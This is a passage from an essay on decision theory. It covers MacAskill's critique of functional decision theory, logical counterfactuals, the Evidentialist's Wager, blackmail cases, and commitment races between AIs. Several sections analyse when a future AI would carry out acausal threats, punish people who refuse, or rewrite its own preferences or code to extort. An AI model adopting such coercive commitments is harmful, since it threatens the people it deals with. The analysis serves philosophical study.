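An AI that follows EDT gets the message and reasons that paying means there is no scandal, so it pays to lose $100 million instead of $150 million. But its payment doesn't prevent a scandal. Because it would pay, it gets the message 99.6% of the time, and its average loss is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million, or $100.2 million. An AI that always refused would lose an average of only $0.6 million, from the occasional scandal.

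Followers of functional decision theory (FDT) say that it matters why your choice is evidence about something far away, not just that it is. If you and your twin run the same procedure, it is logically impossible for one of you to cooperate while the other defects. A causal theorist imagines your choice changing while your twin's stays the same, which can't happen.

Soares and Fallenstein accept that defecting is sometimes right. If you can alter an agent's code after somebody has copied it, you should make it defect, because the copy won't change. But if you are writing the code that both will run, you should make it cooperate. They think an agent who is still deciding is in the second position, while a causal theorist would say it is in the first, because the copy has already been made.

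### The bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks FDT leads to a conclusion nobody should accept. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) describes two open boxes, Left and Right, and you must take one. Left contains a bomb that will slowly burn you to death if you take that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100.

A predictor who died long ago simulated you to see which of two boxes, Left or Right, you would take. If she predicted Right, she put a bomb in Left; otherwise, she left that box empty. She makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left you a note saying that she predicted Right and put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

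Followers of CDT and EDT pay the $100. A follower of FDT takes Left and burns. She reasons that if her procedure output "Left", the simulation would have done so too, and there would be no bomb. Someone with a policy of taking Right pays $100 almost every time, while someone with a policy of taking Left pays nothing and has a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of dying. Taking Left is therefore the better policy unless avoiding that death is worth more than $100 × 10²⁴, or $10²⁶, to you.

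MacAskill objects that you can see the bomb, so you aren't choosing a policy. Under his proposed principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, if you are certain what state the world is in and what each option will bring you, you should take the option that brings you most. He thinks any plausible decision theory has to respect this principle, and FDT doesn't.

This objection is much more damaging to acausal blackmail than to acausal trade. When you give half your resources to a distant agent's goals, you don't know what it will do, so Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply. It does apply to Bob, who threatened Alice from the future, once he knows she has refused to pay. Punishing her leaves him 5 worse off and gains him nothing, just as taking Left burns you and gains you nothing. If you are sure you should take Right, you should probably also think Bob would be irrational to follow through.

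Evidential decision theory (EDT) doesn't give Bob a reason to punish Alice either. He already knows that she refused, so punishing her can't be evidence that she gave in, though it might be evidence about other targets whose answers he hasn't seen. Someone who accepts EDT can therefore believe in acausal trade without believing that a rational agent would carry out an acausal threat. The second belief requires something like functional decision theory (FDT) or updateless decision theory (UDT). But the risk to Alice depends on how Bob actually decides, and an AI could follow FDT even if every philosopher rejected it.

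Defenders of FDT have several replies to the bomb case. Abram Demski argues that a description of a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it. MacAskill's description implies that other outcomes were possible and gives their probabilities, so Demski thinks we can insist on judging the agent by how well she does across all of them. By that measure, taking Left is optimal given the probabilities in the description.

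MacAskill gave a counterexample to judging choices by your earlier expectations. Suppose you expected to prefer an avocado sandwich to a hummus one, but have since tasted both and prefer hummus. He thought this way of judging would make you choose avocado. Demski replied that you judge whole policies from the earlier standpoint, and that even before you tasted them, the best policy was to choose whichever sandwich you turned out to like.

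Another commenter asked what the simulated you sees. If the simulation saw an empty Left box, then seeing a bomb means you are in the one case where the predictor made a mistake, and even a follower of UDT takes Right. Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) avoids this problem by having the predictor ask what you would do if you saw the bomb. The commenter also accepted that one version of the argument works, at least against applying UDT to humans.

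Some followers of FDT say that you can't tell whether you are the simulation, and that if you are, choosing Left would save the real you. Bentham's Bulldog replies that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so you would know you aren't it. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that even if you might be the simulation, it isn't clear why you should care about the person outside it if you are self-interested.

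### Whether two minds run the same procedure

MacAskill's other main objection would apply even if FDT gave good advice about bombs. He thinks there is often no fact about whether two physical things run the same algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares had explained subjunctive dependence with two calculators that compute the same sum. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours, except that it shows a minus sign wherever ours doesn't and omits it wherever ours does.

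If a minus sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then negates it, so the two calculators run different algorithms. But people in that country may write a minus sign in front of positive numbers, in which case the two run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. Which description is right depends on how someone interprets the display, not on anything inside either calculator.

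A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) needs to know what else would change if she decided differently. If the answer depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation, so does the theory's advice to her. MacAskill raises this objection even for cases in which the predictor simulates her. Philosophers have tried to say when a physical process carries out a computation, but on most of their accounts a single process carries out a great many at once. Part of the US economy might then happen to match her decision procedure, and when she imagined deciding differently, she would have to imagine the economy changing too.

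The objection is weakest when the other agent is a perfect physical copy of you, because any interpretation you choose applies to both of you and gives the same result. With an alien, there may be no common interpretation. You would first have to decide which of its internal states count as considering a gift and which of its movements count as giving. Depending on the interpretation, it might be running your procedure and arriving at "give", arriving at "keep", or running something else entirely. You and the alien have also had no contact in which to agree on an interpretation.

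An artificial mind is only partly easier to interpret. A programming language fixes what a program's symbols mean, so much of the interpretation is already settled for two AIs written in the same language. The players in program games, who receive each other's source code, are in this position. A human brain isn't written in a programming language, so a claimed link between a person and a future AI would be well defined at the AI's end at most.

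One way to defend the link is to count only simple interpretations, which would exclude any that need an enormous table to match each state of the economy to a state of your brain. But simplicity comes in degrees. The more an alien's mind differed from yours, the more complicated the simplest interpretation would become, so you would need a rule for how much complication is too much.

MacAskill raises a similar worry about predictors. Suppose that Scots tend to one-box and English people tend to two-box, and a predictor fills the boxes according to where you come from. She does better than chance without running anything like your reasoning, so a follower of FDT should treat the link as a mere correlation and take both boxes. Suppose the predictor then becomes slightly more sophisticated at each step until she is simulating you. At some point a tiny change in her must switch FDT's answer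 from two boxes to one, which MacAskill finds implausible.

Bentham's Bulldog makes this more precise with two versions of a case. In one, the predictor looks for a gene that matches people's choices 99.9% of the time. In the other, she runs a simulation that makes the same predictions, including the same errors. Yet a follower of FDT takes both boxes in the first version and one box in the second.

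Distant traders could easily face this problem. Two civilisations that reason differently might both value fairness because evolution favoured it in both places. Each one's generosity would then be good evidence of the other's. A follower of EDT could rely on that evidence, but a follower of FDT would have to know how much of the match came from shared reasoning. Demski suggested to MacAskill that followers of FDT could accept two-boxing against the crude predictors. MacAskill thinks this gives up most of FDT's appeal, since people who favour one-boxing don't seem to care how the predictor makes its prediction.

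Demski replied publicly that "FDT" is an umbrella term, and vague partly by design. He said UDT is more definite, because an agent can look for the policy with the highest expected value according to her own prior probabilities. He thinks this makes perfect sense for a single player. But acausal trade involves several players and uncertainty about logic, and he said UDT doesn't deal with either.

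### What if a fixed procedure had a different output?

Even if everyone agreed which minds run which procedures, a follower of functional decision theory would still have to ask what would be true if her procedure gave a different output from the one it actually gives. Such questions are called logical counterfactuals, and Soares and Fallenstein say that a satisfactory theory for answering them "does not yet exist".

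Take a deterministic program that, on its actual input, outputs "keep". To decide well, it should compare keeping with giving. There are several ways it could try to work out what giving would lead to, and each runs into trouble:

- It could use conditional probabilities, as in EDT. But with a full enough description of itself, it gives "I give" a probability of zero, and a probability conditional on something with probability zero is undefined.
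- It could leave itself a little uncertain about what it will do. But perhaps it would only ever give if a cosmic ray hit its circuits. It would then associate giving with being damaged, and might reject giving for that reason.
- It could intervene on its own act, as in CDT. But this leaves its twin's act unchanged, although the twin runs the same program. It also has to treat the act as a single event, when the act really comes from thousands of transistors that might, for example, overheat.
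- It could use ordinary logic to deduce what follows from "this program outputs 'give'". But that statement is false, and provably so, and everything follows from a contradiction. The program could prove that giving would make it rich, and also that giving would ruin it.

A theory of logical counterfactuals would have to say which facts change along with the output and which stay the same. In the twin case, your twin's choice should change, but arithmetic and the weather shouldn't. MacAskill doubts that anyone can specify this. If he tries to imagine 6288 + 1048 not equaling 7336, he has to change the rest of mathematics and the laws of physics too, and he ends up with a world without atoms, which doesn't help someone decide whether to take a box.

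The difficulty is greatest for agents who are alike but not identical, and almost any distant partner would be like that. Bentham's Bulldog asks whether your brother's choice would be different if your procedure had a different output. He understands what it means to think your brother will probably cooperate if you do, but he doesn't think there is any further fact about what your brother's procedure would do in a world where a piece of mathematics came out differently.

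One solution is to use only probabilities, asking what you would expect if you learned that your procedure had a certain output. Bentham's Bulldog points out that this turns FDT into an updateless version of EDT. Imagine a world where a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. If you learned that your procedure tells you to smoke, you would expect to have the lesion, so you would abstain, which followers of FDT think is a mistake. You could try to avoid this by counting only the effects on other algorithms, but he then adds a machine that checks for the lesion and harms people who have it. The problem returns because the machine is running an algorithm.

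Some people might settle for updateless EDT. They would lose FDT's answer in the smoking case, but they would only need to know ordinary correlations, not which minds run the same algorithm.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that causal theorists also have to imagine impossible things, such as an agent's body taking one box while her decision procedure says to take two. Schwarz denies this in a passage quoted by Bentham's Bulldog. He thinks that when we ask what would happen if you took one box, we imagine your procedure choosing one box as well. Demski replies that other theories share FDT's difficulty, since EDT also goes wrong for computer programs that can prove too much about their own behaviour. That seems right, and Soares and Fallenstein's list supports it. But this shared difficulty matters more for acausal trade than for ordinary decisions, because a person deciding whether to carry an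 umbrella doesn't need to know what an alien would do if her own procedure were different.

### The Evidentialist's Wager

MacAskill, Vallinder, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that an altruist who is fairly sure of CDT should still usually act as a follower of EDT would. They mean the argument to apply to FDT as well, although MacAskill rejects FDT.

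Their main example is a version of Newcomb's problem with medicine in place of money. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a reliable predictor expected you to take only B, and otherwise nothing. For simplicity, suppose that the predictor is never wrong. By EDT's calculation, taking only B is 9 lives better. By CDT's, taking both is 1 life better. If c is the probability you give to EDT being right, and you weigh each theory's stakes by how likely it is, you should take only B when:

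- 9c > 1 − c
- c > 10%

Suppose that 1,000 people elsewhere in the universe face the same problem and will choose as you do. Taking only B is then evidence that each of them also saves nine more lives, so for EDT the stakes rise to 9 × 1,001 = 9,009 lives. For CDT they are still 1 life, because you have no effect on the others. You should now take only B if c is above 1 in 9,010. In a big enough universe, even a very small credence in EDT could be enough reason to take only B.

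MacAskill and colleagues claim less than this calculation suggests. They say you should hedge when the stakes differ greatly and your credences in the theories "aren't very different". Without the second condition, any theory could determine your decisions if its stakes were large enough.

MacAskill and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that you should reject hedging and simply do whatever the correct theory recommends. Suppose that box A is empty and you are 90% sure of CDT. According to CDT, taking box A as well makes no difference, but according to EDT it makes a large one, so it seems obvious that you should take only B. Next, suppose that box A contains a stick of gum, and that B will contain a million doses of the cure if the predictor expected you to leave the gum. Most of us would leave it. If only the gum were at stake for EDT and the million doses were at stake for CDT, most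 of us would take both boxes. They also ran an experiment, in which people were more likely to one-box when more was at stake for EDT.

The third case is a $5 book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is right. With lives at stake, not buying it would be reckless. But if you should just follow the correct theory, you shouldn't buy the book, because you would do better to act on that theory straight away and save the $5.

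Comparing the stakes also requires a common scale for the two theories, and the number of lives saved seems an obvious choice. A convinced causal theorist may say that EDT's 9,009 lives aren't lives she could save, only lives she would be pleased to hear about. A proponent of the Wager would answer that this objection just repeats her reason for favouring CDT, and she has already admitted she might be wrong.

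The Wager also needs enough distant agents whose choices match yours. Some might reliably do the opposite, and if there were as many of them, your choice would be no evidence overall of what distant agents do. That balance seems unlikely, because shared reasoning explains why agents would match and there is no equally obvious reason for them to do the opposite. An infinite universe would contain plenty of matching agents, but if infinitely many lives are saved whatever you do, it is hard to say how your choice could be evidence that more are saved.

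None of this helps somebody who cares only about herself, because what happens to people elsewhere doesn't raise her stakes. It helps altruists who want to cooperate across a large universe, as Oesterheld proposes, but it might also help a threatener. Suppose an AI gives UDT a 12% chance of being right, and half its targets comply. With the earlier figures, its policy of punishing gains an average of 47.5 per target under UDT, while punishing someone who has refused loses 5 under CDT. Since 0.12 × 47.5 is more than 0.88 × 5, an AI that hedged between the theories in this way would carry out the punishment.

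### Reading the theories as advice about commitments

Many of these disputes might go away if CDT and FDT answer different questions. MacAskill suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares are really looking for the best decision procedure to have, while causal theorists are asking which act is right. The two can differ, as in chess, where you win by checkmating your opponent, but beginners play better if they follow rules like not bringing the queen out too early.

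MacAskill proposes using CDT to assess everything, including acts, characters and rules. On this view, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma is the right act, but it is better to be someone who cooperates if other people can tell what you are like and treat you accordingly. He also doesn't think FDT would always be the best procedure to have. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, for example, you would want your daughter to follow something else. Yudkowsky and Soares set such cases aside as unfair because the outcome depends on more than what the agent does. MacAskill replies that they haven't managed to define a fair problem.

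In an attack on FDT posted on 29 June 2026, Bentham's Bulldog argued that a disposition can be useful without being rational. If a blackmailer approaches only people he expects to pay, it is better to be someone who refuses, but Bentham's Bulldog thinks it can still be rational to pay once the blackmail has begun. On 8 July, Schmied suggested accepting this and calling the useful part "commitment theory". You might decide, once and for all, to act from now on as you would have wanted to bind yourself to act. Schmied thinks someone who did this would make the same choices as a follower of FDT, without having to claim that she can change the past or that burning to death is rational.

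The decision theorist Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Schmied's essay, went further and said that CDT is right about rational acts and FDT is right about rational algorithms, and that Newcomb's problem shows the rational algorithm doesn't always produce the rational act. Schmied disagreed. He thinks followers of FDT are making a stranger claim, that the act which looks irrational really is the correct one, and he thinks they are right but haven't explained why. He tries to supply the explanation in a series of posts, *Decision theory and metaphysics*. Another commenter on LessWrong didn't want to give up the word "rational" before anyone had ruled out a better account of what it means.

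In a related exchange on LessWrong, under Bentham's Bulldog's post, someone imagined a follower of CDT whom you wouldn't want to hire because he would steal from your house. A commenter replied that deciding to follow FDT is itself an action, and it causes you not to steal later. If the job applicant can do that, it isn't clear why he can't bind himself in some other way and still follow CDT.

Recasting FDT as advice about commitments doesn't give a follower of CDT a reason to trade acausally, since she still can't make a commitment that would reach a distant agent. Schmied also accepts that when another agent is similar but not identical to you, you still need the right counterfactuals to decide what to commit to. He says this is a separate issue that his framework doesn't settle.

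## Whether a rational target would refuse a threat

Suppose that one choice can depend on another without causation between them, as followers of functional decision theory (FDT) believe. Bob's policy of punishing Alice for refusing then works because she foresees it and gives in. But if he can predict that she would refuse anyway, he has no reason to adopt it. The dependence that makes Bob's threat possible might therefore also give Alice a defence against it.

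### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares examine this defence in a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and you. She has written a program that will publish it online, which would cost each of you $1,000,000. Once she starts the program, only a payment of $1,000 from you within 24 hours can stop it. She doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts it only if she predicts that you will pay, and her predictions are perfect. You receive a letter from her, which means the program is running.

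The target can't hope that the threatener will lose her nerve, because the threatener has nothing left to decide. A target who follows causal decision theory (CDT) sees that paying will cost her $1,000 and prevent a loss of $1,000,000, so she pays. One who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) also pays, because once she has the letter, learning that she had paid would be much better news than learning that she had refused.

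A follower of FDT asks what would happen if her decision procedure gave each answer on receiving such a letter:

| Answer to the letter | Blackmailer's choice | Your loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Starts the program | $1,000 |
| Refuse | Doesn't start it | $0 |

She therefore refuses, for the same reason she leaves the $1,000 behind when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The blackmailer foresees this and leaves her alone. Followers of CDT and EDT each lose $1,000, because the blackmailer can count on them to pay.

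Before the blackmailer makes her prediction, followers of CDT and EDT would pay for a way to bind themselves to refuse. A follower of FDT doesn't need one. Even after receiving the letter, she wouldn't want to switch temporarily to CDT, because a blackmailer has reason to target anyone who would switch on receiving a letter.

### A letter with no threat in it

EDT has another weakness, which someone with no power to hurt you can exploit. Soares and Fallenstein's AI paid $100 million because paying was a sign that there was no scandal. The researcher asked for the money only if there was a scandal or the AI would pay, but not both. Logicians call this kind of "or" XOR, so Soares and Fallenstein call the scheme "XOR blackmail".

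Yudkowsky and Soares retell the story with a predictor who sends you a letter of this kind about a rumour that your house has termites. A follower of EDT pays, although her house has termites just as often as anyone else's. A follower of CDT refuses because paying can't get rid of termites. A follower of FDT also refuses. When she imagines her procedure giving a different answer, she imagines the predictor sending the letter in different circumstances, but the termites stay where they are. So only FDT recommends refusing in both cases:

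| Theory | Mechanical blackmail | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Pay | Refuse |
| EDT | Pay | Pay |
| FDT | Refuse | Refuse |

In the smoking case, defenders of EDT answer that someone who notices her own craving already has all the evidence that smoking would give her. They can't give that answer here, because a follower of EDT pays the predictor even if she knows exactly how her own mind works. Levinstein and Soares argue that FDT deals with the counterexamples to both EDT and CDT.

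XOR blackmail isn't much use to a distant threatener, though. The predictor makes her money by choosing when to send a letter, and an agent that has no contact with you can't send one.

### When the threatener makes mistakes

FDT can recommend refusing even if the blackmailer sometimes predicts wrongly. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 9 in every 10,000 people who would refuse. A policy of refusing then loses $900 on average (0.0009 × $1,000,000), while a policy of paying always loses $1,000, so a follower of FDT refuses. They refuse even after getting a letter, when they know that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will lose them the full million.

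If the error rate is above 0.1%, she pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as an example of such a rate, but this looks like a slip for 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing would lose her only $110 on average.)

You can turn this into a general rule. Let a be the probability that you face the threat if your policy is to refuse, and b the probability that you face it if your policy is to pay. Let C be the cost of complying and H the harm from the punishment. Refusing is the better policy if:

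a × H < b × C

FDT therefore doesn't recommend refusing every threat. For refusal to be the better choice, the threatener has to spare refusers more reliably as the punishment grows relative to the demand. If complying costs 100 and a certain punishment would cost 1,000,000, refusing is better only if refusers face the threat less than one ten-thousandth as often as people who pay. A threatener that is careless about whom it threatens can get money out of followers of FDT that a careful one couldn't, as long as it is able to carry out the punishments.

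In the extreme case, the threatener punishes everyone who refuses, whether or not the threat could have influenced them. Then a equals b, and a follower of FDT, like a follower of CDT, complies whenever complying is less bad than the punishment.

A critic on LessWrong argued that FDT fails badly when the threatener makes a mistake and the stakes are high enough. In the critic's version of mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer has a curse instead of a program, and the curse will kill both of you unless you pay. A follower of FDT who gets the letter refuses and dies. The critic thinks refusing makes sense only if you identify with all your counterparts in other possible worlds, most of whom never got a letter, whereas a real person lives only in the world where she dies.

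A commenter replied that if refusing couldn't have prevented the threat, the blackmailer's choice never depended on yours, and FDT recommends paying. This answers the objection only if the blackmailer ignores what you would do. If the blackmailer takes it into account but makes a mistake, FDT does recommend accepting a small chance of death, as it does when it recommends taking the box with the bomb.

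But the chance would have to be very small. If your life is worth $10 million to you, refusing to pay $1,000 is the better policy only if the blackmailer wrongly targets fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the people who would refuse. People take risks of that size to save money or time, though they don't usually know that they will be the one who dies.

### Paying once the threat has arrived

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz makes the demand smaller instead of making the harm larger. In his example, you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer wants $1 to keep quiet. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting people but not infallible, so even a follower of functional decision theory could face this demand. You are also certain that you will never face a similar situation again, so refusing won't deter future blackmailers.

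Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. Followers of FDT refuse because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed, but he can't see how that is relevant: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He also finds FDT's way of evaluating the choice peculiar. If the blackmailer could predict her perfectly, a follower of FDT would judge refusing by imagining a world in which she never got a demand, so she would be judging an act only by situations in which she doesn't perform it.

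Schwarz's example requires a very reliable blackmailer. If ruin would cost you $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing to pay $1 only if the blackmailer wrongly targets fewer than one in a million people who would refuse. But Schwarz's objection doesn't depend on the numbers, and he admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

Followers of FDT reply that you should judge the policy, and that people with a policy of refusing lose less money. Schwarz answers that this depends on which people you compare. Those who would refuse do better among everyone a blackmailer might have considered, but those who pay do far better among people who have already received a demand. He accepts that an engineer designing an agent to do well over its lifetime should make the wider comparison, but he doesn't think this shows that refusing is rational for someone who has already received a demand.

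The philosopher Derek Parfit described a case that separates the two questions. A robber threatens to kill your children unless you open a safe. You take a drug that makes you briefly irrational, and you tell him to go ahead and kill them because you love them. He now has no way to make you open the safe, so he may as well leave. Taking the drug was rational, and most philosophers would accept this without concluding that what you said under its influence was also rational.

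Schwarz also points out that a follower of FDT considers what would happen if FDT itself gave different advice, and not just what would happen if her own dispositions were different. In his example, you know that having children would make your life miserable, and you believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, you would probably never have been born, so a follower of FDT has children and is miserable. A follower of CDT with the same father doesn't have children and has a better life. A defender of FDT can answer that this compares people with different advantages, because your father wouldn't have had you if he had followed CDT.

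This feature of FDT matters for distant threats because a threatener that has never met you might be able to predict what people who reason like you would do, even if it can't predict you individually.

Schwarz also suggests avoiding blackmail by changing what the target wants instead of her decision theory. A follower of CDT who would rather ruin both herself and the blackmailer than submit has a good reason to refuse, and blackmailers will leave her alone. In mechanical blackmail, her revenge would have to be worth more than $999,000 to her. Critics object that this replaces the original problem with an easier one, since the question was what someone should do if she only wants to lose as little money as possible.

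The same change would also help a threatener. If Bob got more satisfaction from punishing Alice for refusing than the 5 he loses by doing it, he would punish her even if he followed CDT and believed his decision had no bearing on hers. A threatener with a grudge therefore doesn't need FDT or updateless decision theory (UDT) to carry out a threat, and Alice can't assume that Bob will be indifferent to her refusal once it has happened.

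Schwarz's intuition is also less troubling for Alice than for someone who has already received a blackmail letter, because Bob doesn't exist yet and no message from him ever reaches her. If he will punish only people whom a threat could have influenced, then refusing firmly may help cause him to leave her alone. This counts in favour of refusing even if she follows CDT.

### Telling a threat from an offer

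A follower of FDT who wants to trade acausally can't ignore every agent that attaches conditions to what it does, because conditional gifts are one of the main ways such trade might work. In 2010, Yudkowsky proposed accepting beneficial trades and ignoring threats, though he wasn't sure how to derive this rule. To follow it, you have to be able to tell a trade from a threat.

In the earlier example, you and a distant agent have 100 units each. The agent's policy is to give half if it predicts that you will give half, and otherwise to keep everything. You end up with 200 if you both give and 100 if you both keep.

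If the agent would have kept everything had it never thought about you, this is an offer, because it gives you the chance to have 200 instead of 100. But suppose the agent likes your goals and would have given half of its resources to them anyway. You would then have had 250 while keeping everything of your own. If the agent realises that you respond to incentives and decides to withhold its gift unless you give too, it is using the prospect of 100 to push you from 250 down to 200.

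The agent's policy and your payoffs are the same in both versions, yet under Yudkowsky's rule, in one you should give and in the other you should keep. To apply the rule, you need to know what the agent would have done if it hadn't expected you to respond. You can't observe this baseline because that situation never occurs.

You could still try to tell extortion from trade by asking what the other party would have done if you hadn't been there. Suppose a child is drowning where you can't reach her, and a man nearby demands $1,000 to pull her out. If he would have saved her for nothing in your absence, he is extorting money from you. If he doesn't care whether children drown, he is selling you a service. This test gives a clear answer, but it also means that only people who don't care about drowning children can charge for saving them without committing extortion.

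An agent that can rewrite its own preferences could exploit this. Imagine an AI that makes itself enjoy torturing people, then offers to stop if you pay it. It would have carried on torturing them if you hadn't been there, so by the test this is an offer. You could still call it a threat if the AI acquired the taste in order to get your money, but then you would need to know how the AI came to want what it wants and, if someone else built it, what the builder wanted.

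Game theorists do have formal definitions. On one textbook account, you threaten someone if you commit yourself to an act that would harm both of you, should they do something you don't want. You make a promise if you commit yourself to an act that would help them at a cost to you, should they do what you want. Bob's policy towards Alice is a threat by this definition, because punishing her would leave him 5 worse off. A bank that will repossess your home if you stop paying the mortgage isn't threatening you, provided that repossession is simply how it gets its money back. (This matters in practice, since somebody who ignored the bank on the principle of ignoring all threats would lose the house.)

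*Is that a threat?*, a paper on the philosophy of language, uses game theory to explain what kind of action a threat is, and sorts threats into conditional, categorical and covert ones. The textbook definition of a threat takes preferences as already fixed, so an AI that has learned to enjoy torture isn't making a threat, because torturing people no longer goes against its preferences.

LessWrong's *Blackmail / Extortion* defines extortion as threatening someone to get them to give you something, which doesn't explain what counts as a threat. Armstrong tried to find a definition through further examples involving the Baron and the Countess, and by his own account failed. In one, the Baron has ordered some goods to be given to charity, and cancels the order only because keeping the goods gives him influence over the Countess. He is changing what he would otherwise have done in order to influence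 her, as a blackmailer does, but so is a shopkeeper who keeps stock in order to sell it.

Some bargains have more than one reasonable baseline. Suppose two people will receive $10 if they agree how to divide it and nothing if they don't, and one of them insists on $6. She is offering the other person $4 if the baseline is no agreement, but if the baseline is an equal split, she is threatening to destroy his $5 unless he gives her an extra dollar. Nobody seems to have a formal version of FDT or UDT from which Yudkowsky's rule follows, and any such theory would have to settle cases like this one.

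### Commitment races

Refusing protects a target because the threatener expects her to refuse and can't change her mind. But a threatener can be just as stubborn. In *The Blackmail Equation*, the Baron profits because the Countess treats his tactic as settled. Since they would each lose 100 if the affair came out, she could equally have threatened to reveal it unless he paid her. Whoever first convinces the other that their tactic is fixed gets the money.

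The same difficulty arises with the threatener that gains 100 from compliance and loses 5 by punishing. Suppose complying costs the target 100 and the punishment costs her 1,000,000. Each can choose between a policy that responds to the other's and one that doesn't. The threatener's payoff comes first:

| | Target refuses every threat | Target pays anyone who will really punish her |
|---|---|---|
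| Threatener punishes only if the threat could work | 0, 0 | 100, −100 |
| Threatener punishes every refusal | −5, −1,000,000 | 100, −100 |

If the target is certain to refuse, the threatener does better to leave her alone, and if the threatener is certain to punish every refusal, the target does better to pay. Either arrangement is stable, so each has a reason to commit first. If both commit without knowing that the other has, the threatener loses 5 and the target loses 1,000,000.

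In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes this as a danger for agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether their current options result from someone's past malice. He calls such agents bullies, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. When two of them play chicken, the first driver to throw out her steering wheel wins, but if both do it at once, they crash.

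According to Kokotajlo, which agent moves "first" depends on what each has learned about the other when it commits itself, so the first mover need not act earlier in time. A future AI could move first against someone alive today if she works out its policy before she has settled her own. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's angry advice not to think about blackmailers in detail. It also suggests that someone moves first if she decides to refuse all such threats before working out what any particular threatener would do.

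Acausal bargaining might make the race to commit first worse. If other agents can predict your thoughts, you can't bluff, and while you think, you might discover another agent's commitment that you then have to accommodate. You therefore have a reason to commit before you have thought enough to choose wisely.

*The Commitment Races problem* illustrates the danger with two AIs that both resolve to punish anyone who bullies them but define bullying differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain.

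Two AIs that both refuse unfair deals might still fight if they define fairness differently. Suppose they have 10 units to share and get nothing if they fight. The first AI can use all 10, but the second can't use more than 6. The Nash solution gives them 5 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each of them 62.5% of its maximum, which is 6.25 for the first and 3.75 for the second. If the first AI insists on its Kalai-Smorodinsky share and the second on its Nash share, their demands add up to 11.25 and they fight, each believing it is only resisting a bully.

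Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents might fail to see this coming, because the race pushes them to commit early, when they know less than they will later. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but he thinks AIs could bind themselves more easily, by altering their own code, and might be harder to retaliate against. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets. This could have gone badly, he points out, if she had been able to make commitments she couldn't break. Still, he isn't certain that commitment races are a serious problem.

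Followers of FDT have a reply to stubborn threateners. If a boulder rolls towards your car, you should swerve, because swerving doesn't make boulders more likely to roll at you. If someone has made himself as unable to turn aside as a boulder because he expects drivers to swerve, you should keep going, because then nobody has a reason to do this. But to apply this rule, you have to know why the threatener is stubborn, which brings back the problem of looking into its history. A threatener could also apply the same rule to you. If you have made yourself stubborn to avoid giving in, it can ignore your stubbornness, so that targets have no reason to become stubborn.

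DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that updateless reasoning solves only part of the problem. It can stop agents from making commitments that ignore obvious contingencies, but each agent still has a reason to limit how much its decisions depend on the other's, so they can end up making incompatible demands. He expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but thinks the usual arguments for this are poor.

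Something would have to break the symmetry between threateners and targets. Targets may have an advantage in numbers, because if many of them reason alike, they may all refuse, and the threatener would have nobody to profit from. But in the table, the threatener loses only 5 in a clash while the target loses 1,000,000, so the target has much more reason to back down.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, proposed that artificial superintelligences (ASIs) could escape commitment races if each avoided simulating the other until it had made its own commitment. Four days later, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the idea might stop slightly incompatible demands from leading to disaster.

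### Refusing some of the time

A target that refuses every unfair demand loses a lot when the other party won't back down. Yudkowsky described a policy with smaller losses in a work of fiction where children learn how to divide sweets. The target accepts some unfair demands, but not often enough for anyone to profit by making them.

Suppose again that you and another person can divide $10 if you agree on how, and that you think $5 each is fair. She demands $6, and you accept with a probability just under 5/6. Her average is then just under 5/6 × $6, or $5, so she would have done slightly better to ask for a fair share. You still get your $4 most of the time. If you always accepted, she would gain a dollar by being unfair, and if you always refused, you would both get nothing.

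If she demands $9, you accept with a probability just under 5/9, and again she averages slightly less than $5. You don't punish her more severely for being greedier, because she may honestly have a different idea of what is fair, and a mild response means that you still usually reach an agreement. The two AIs with 10 units to share could do the same. If the second AI accepted the demand for 6.25 with a probability just under 80%, the first would average just under 5, and they would usually avoid a fight.

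The same method works in chicken. Suppose that the payoffs are:

| | Other driver keeps going | Other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| You keep going | You −100, other −100 | You 5, other −1 |
| You swerve | You −1, other 5 | You 0, other 0 |

A fair solution would be to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 2 to each of you on average. If the other driver commits himself to keep going, and you swerve with probability p, he averages:

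5p − 100(1 − p) = 105p − 100

This is less than 2 if p is below 102/105, or about 97.1%. You can therefore swerve 97% of the time and still leave him worse off than if he had agreed to the coin. You would then average about −4 against a committed driver. If you always swerved, you would lose only 1, but every driver would have a reason to commit himself. If you never swerved, you would lose 100 each time you met a committed driver.

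This policy also weakens Schwarz's objection. The blackmailer in mechanical blackmail gains $1,000 if you pay but loses $1,000,000 if you don't. If she goes by her average gain, you could pay up to about 99.9% of the time without making yourself worth blackmailing. If you paid at that rate and she sent you the letter by mistake, you would lose about $2,000 on average instead of $1,000,000.

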